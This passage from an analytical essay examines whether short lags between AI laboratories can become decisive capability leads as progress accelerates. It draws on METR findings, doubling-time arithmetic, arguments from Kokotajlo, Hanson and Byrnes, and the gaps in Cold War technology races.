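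Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and the compute used for each, as well as test scores for unreleased models, and that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow its research down. The removed evidence need not have been about clever algorithms. A rival could save months by learning which investments had paid off, even if it already knew every method. Such information also goes out of date quickly as the models change.

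METR found that Anthropic is developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). Mowshowitz reports METR's range for the speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of it. A laboratory that uses its best model to speed up its own work has an advantage even without a hidden insight, as long as that model is better than its rivals' models. This resembles Yudkowsky's picture of improvements that mainly benefit the project that made them.

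Rivals get some of the same benefit when they use a released model for their own research, but they cannot use one that Anthropic keeps internal. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could be read as steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the internal models are included. If the strongest models stay inside the company, lags between public releases can remain short while its real advantage grows.

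### Whether language models are the right evidence

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, argues that evidence from language models reveals little about the kind of AI he expects to replace them. He thinks an approach closer to the brain's could depend on a few insights and need far less compute than today's models. Such a system might go from unimpressive to superhuman with little further research. If so, its developers could have a decisive lead before anyone else knew the approach worked.

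It is reasonable to limit the argument from lags to laboratories with similar designs. The companies in the record use similar architectures, chips and software, so a method that works at one will probably work at another. Hanson listed shared standards as a separate factor because they make leaked information easier to use. A laboratory with an entirely different design and its rivals would get less help from each other's methods.

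Still, the record of language models is modest evidence of how fast large companies could follow a more radical change. They have the money and staff to copy a new approach, and they reacted quickly to GPT-3 and o1. The evidence is only modest because those were changes within one family of models. Byrnes's view is also hard to test before someone builds the AI he describes.

### When a constant lag becomes a larger lead

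A short lag is not necessarily a small lead. Suppose a measure of capability doubles every D months and a follower is L months behind. The leader's capability is then larger than the follower's by a factor of:

2^(L/D)

The table applies this formula to a lag of four months and to one of seven.

| Doubling time (D) | Lead with a four-month lag | Lead with a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
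| 4 months | 2 times | 3.4 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 11 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 128 times |

If everyone's progress speeds up while the lag stays at four months, the follower falls further behind in capability. To keep the ratio of its capability to the leader's constant, the follower would have to halve its lag every time the doubling time halved.

One estimate puts progress in early 2026 near the bottom of the table. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, estimates that the time horizon of Anthropic's best model rose from about 12 hours to 87 hours in the two months between the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and the announcement of Mythos Preview. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The rise amounts to 2.86 doublings, or one every 0.7 months. At the slow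 end of the analysis's range, one doubling every 1.6 months, a model four months ahead of its rival would still have a time horizon nearly six times as long.

These figures describe a single jump between two models, and the 87 hours were converted from an ECI score, not measured by testing the model on tasks of that length. At one doubling a month, the time horizon would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so it isn't safe to assume that this pace will last. The size of the gap also depends on the measure used. On the ECI, a four-month lag is about five points if scores rise by 14 points a year, and about nine if they rise twice as fast. Neither scale directly measures how much more research, money or power the leader can get from its advantage.

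Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in 2019 that a lead of this kind could let one project dominate the world even if AI improved gradually. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the earlier pace. He also thought the leader could extend its lead by keeping its own discoveries secret while learning from everyone else's, because one company can guard its secrets better than the rest of the economy can.

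A critic replied that a company that refuses to sell its technology falls behind because it has less money for chips and for access to other people's inventions. Hanson had similarly objected in the 2011 debate that a project working alone loses the help of everyone who would have improved its product, and would need a huge advantage to compensate. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support a secretive company for several years. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI earned revenue from strong models while using stronger unreleased ones themselves, so they did not have to choose between selling and holding back.

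In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared AI with earlier technology races, including those for nuclear weapons and rockets. The table gives the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union in four of those races.

| Achievement | First | Second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 37 months |
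| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | Under 1 month |

As with language models, the gaps depend on what counts as a match. The first American in space did not orbit the Earth, and the United States took another nine months to put an astronaut in orbit. Spies inside the American project also helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, as did the knowledge, after Hiroshima, that such a weapon worked.

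The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb for four years and did not take over the world. That is some reassurance about short leads in AI, but if progress speeds up enough, four years of progress could happen in much less time. A four-year lead at one doubling every eight months is six doublings, or 64-fold, and a six-month lead at one doubling a month would be just as large.
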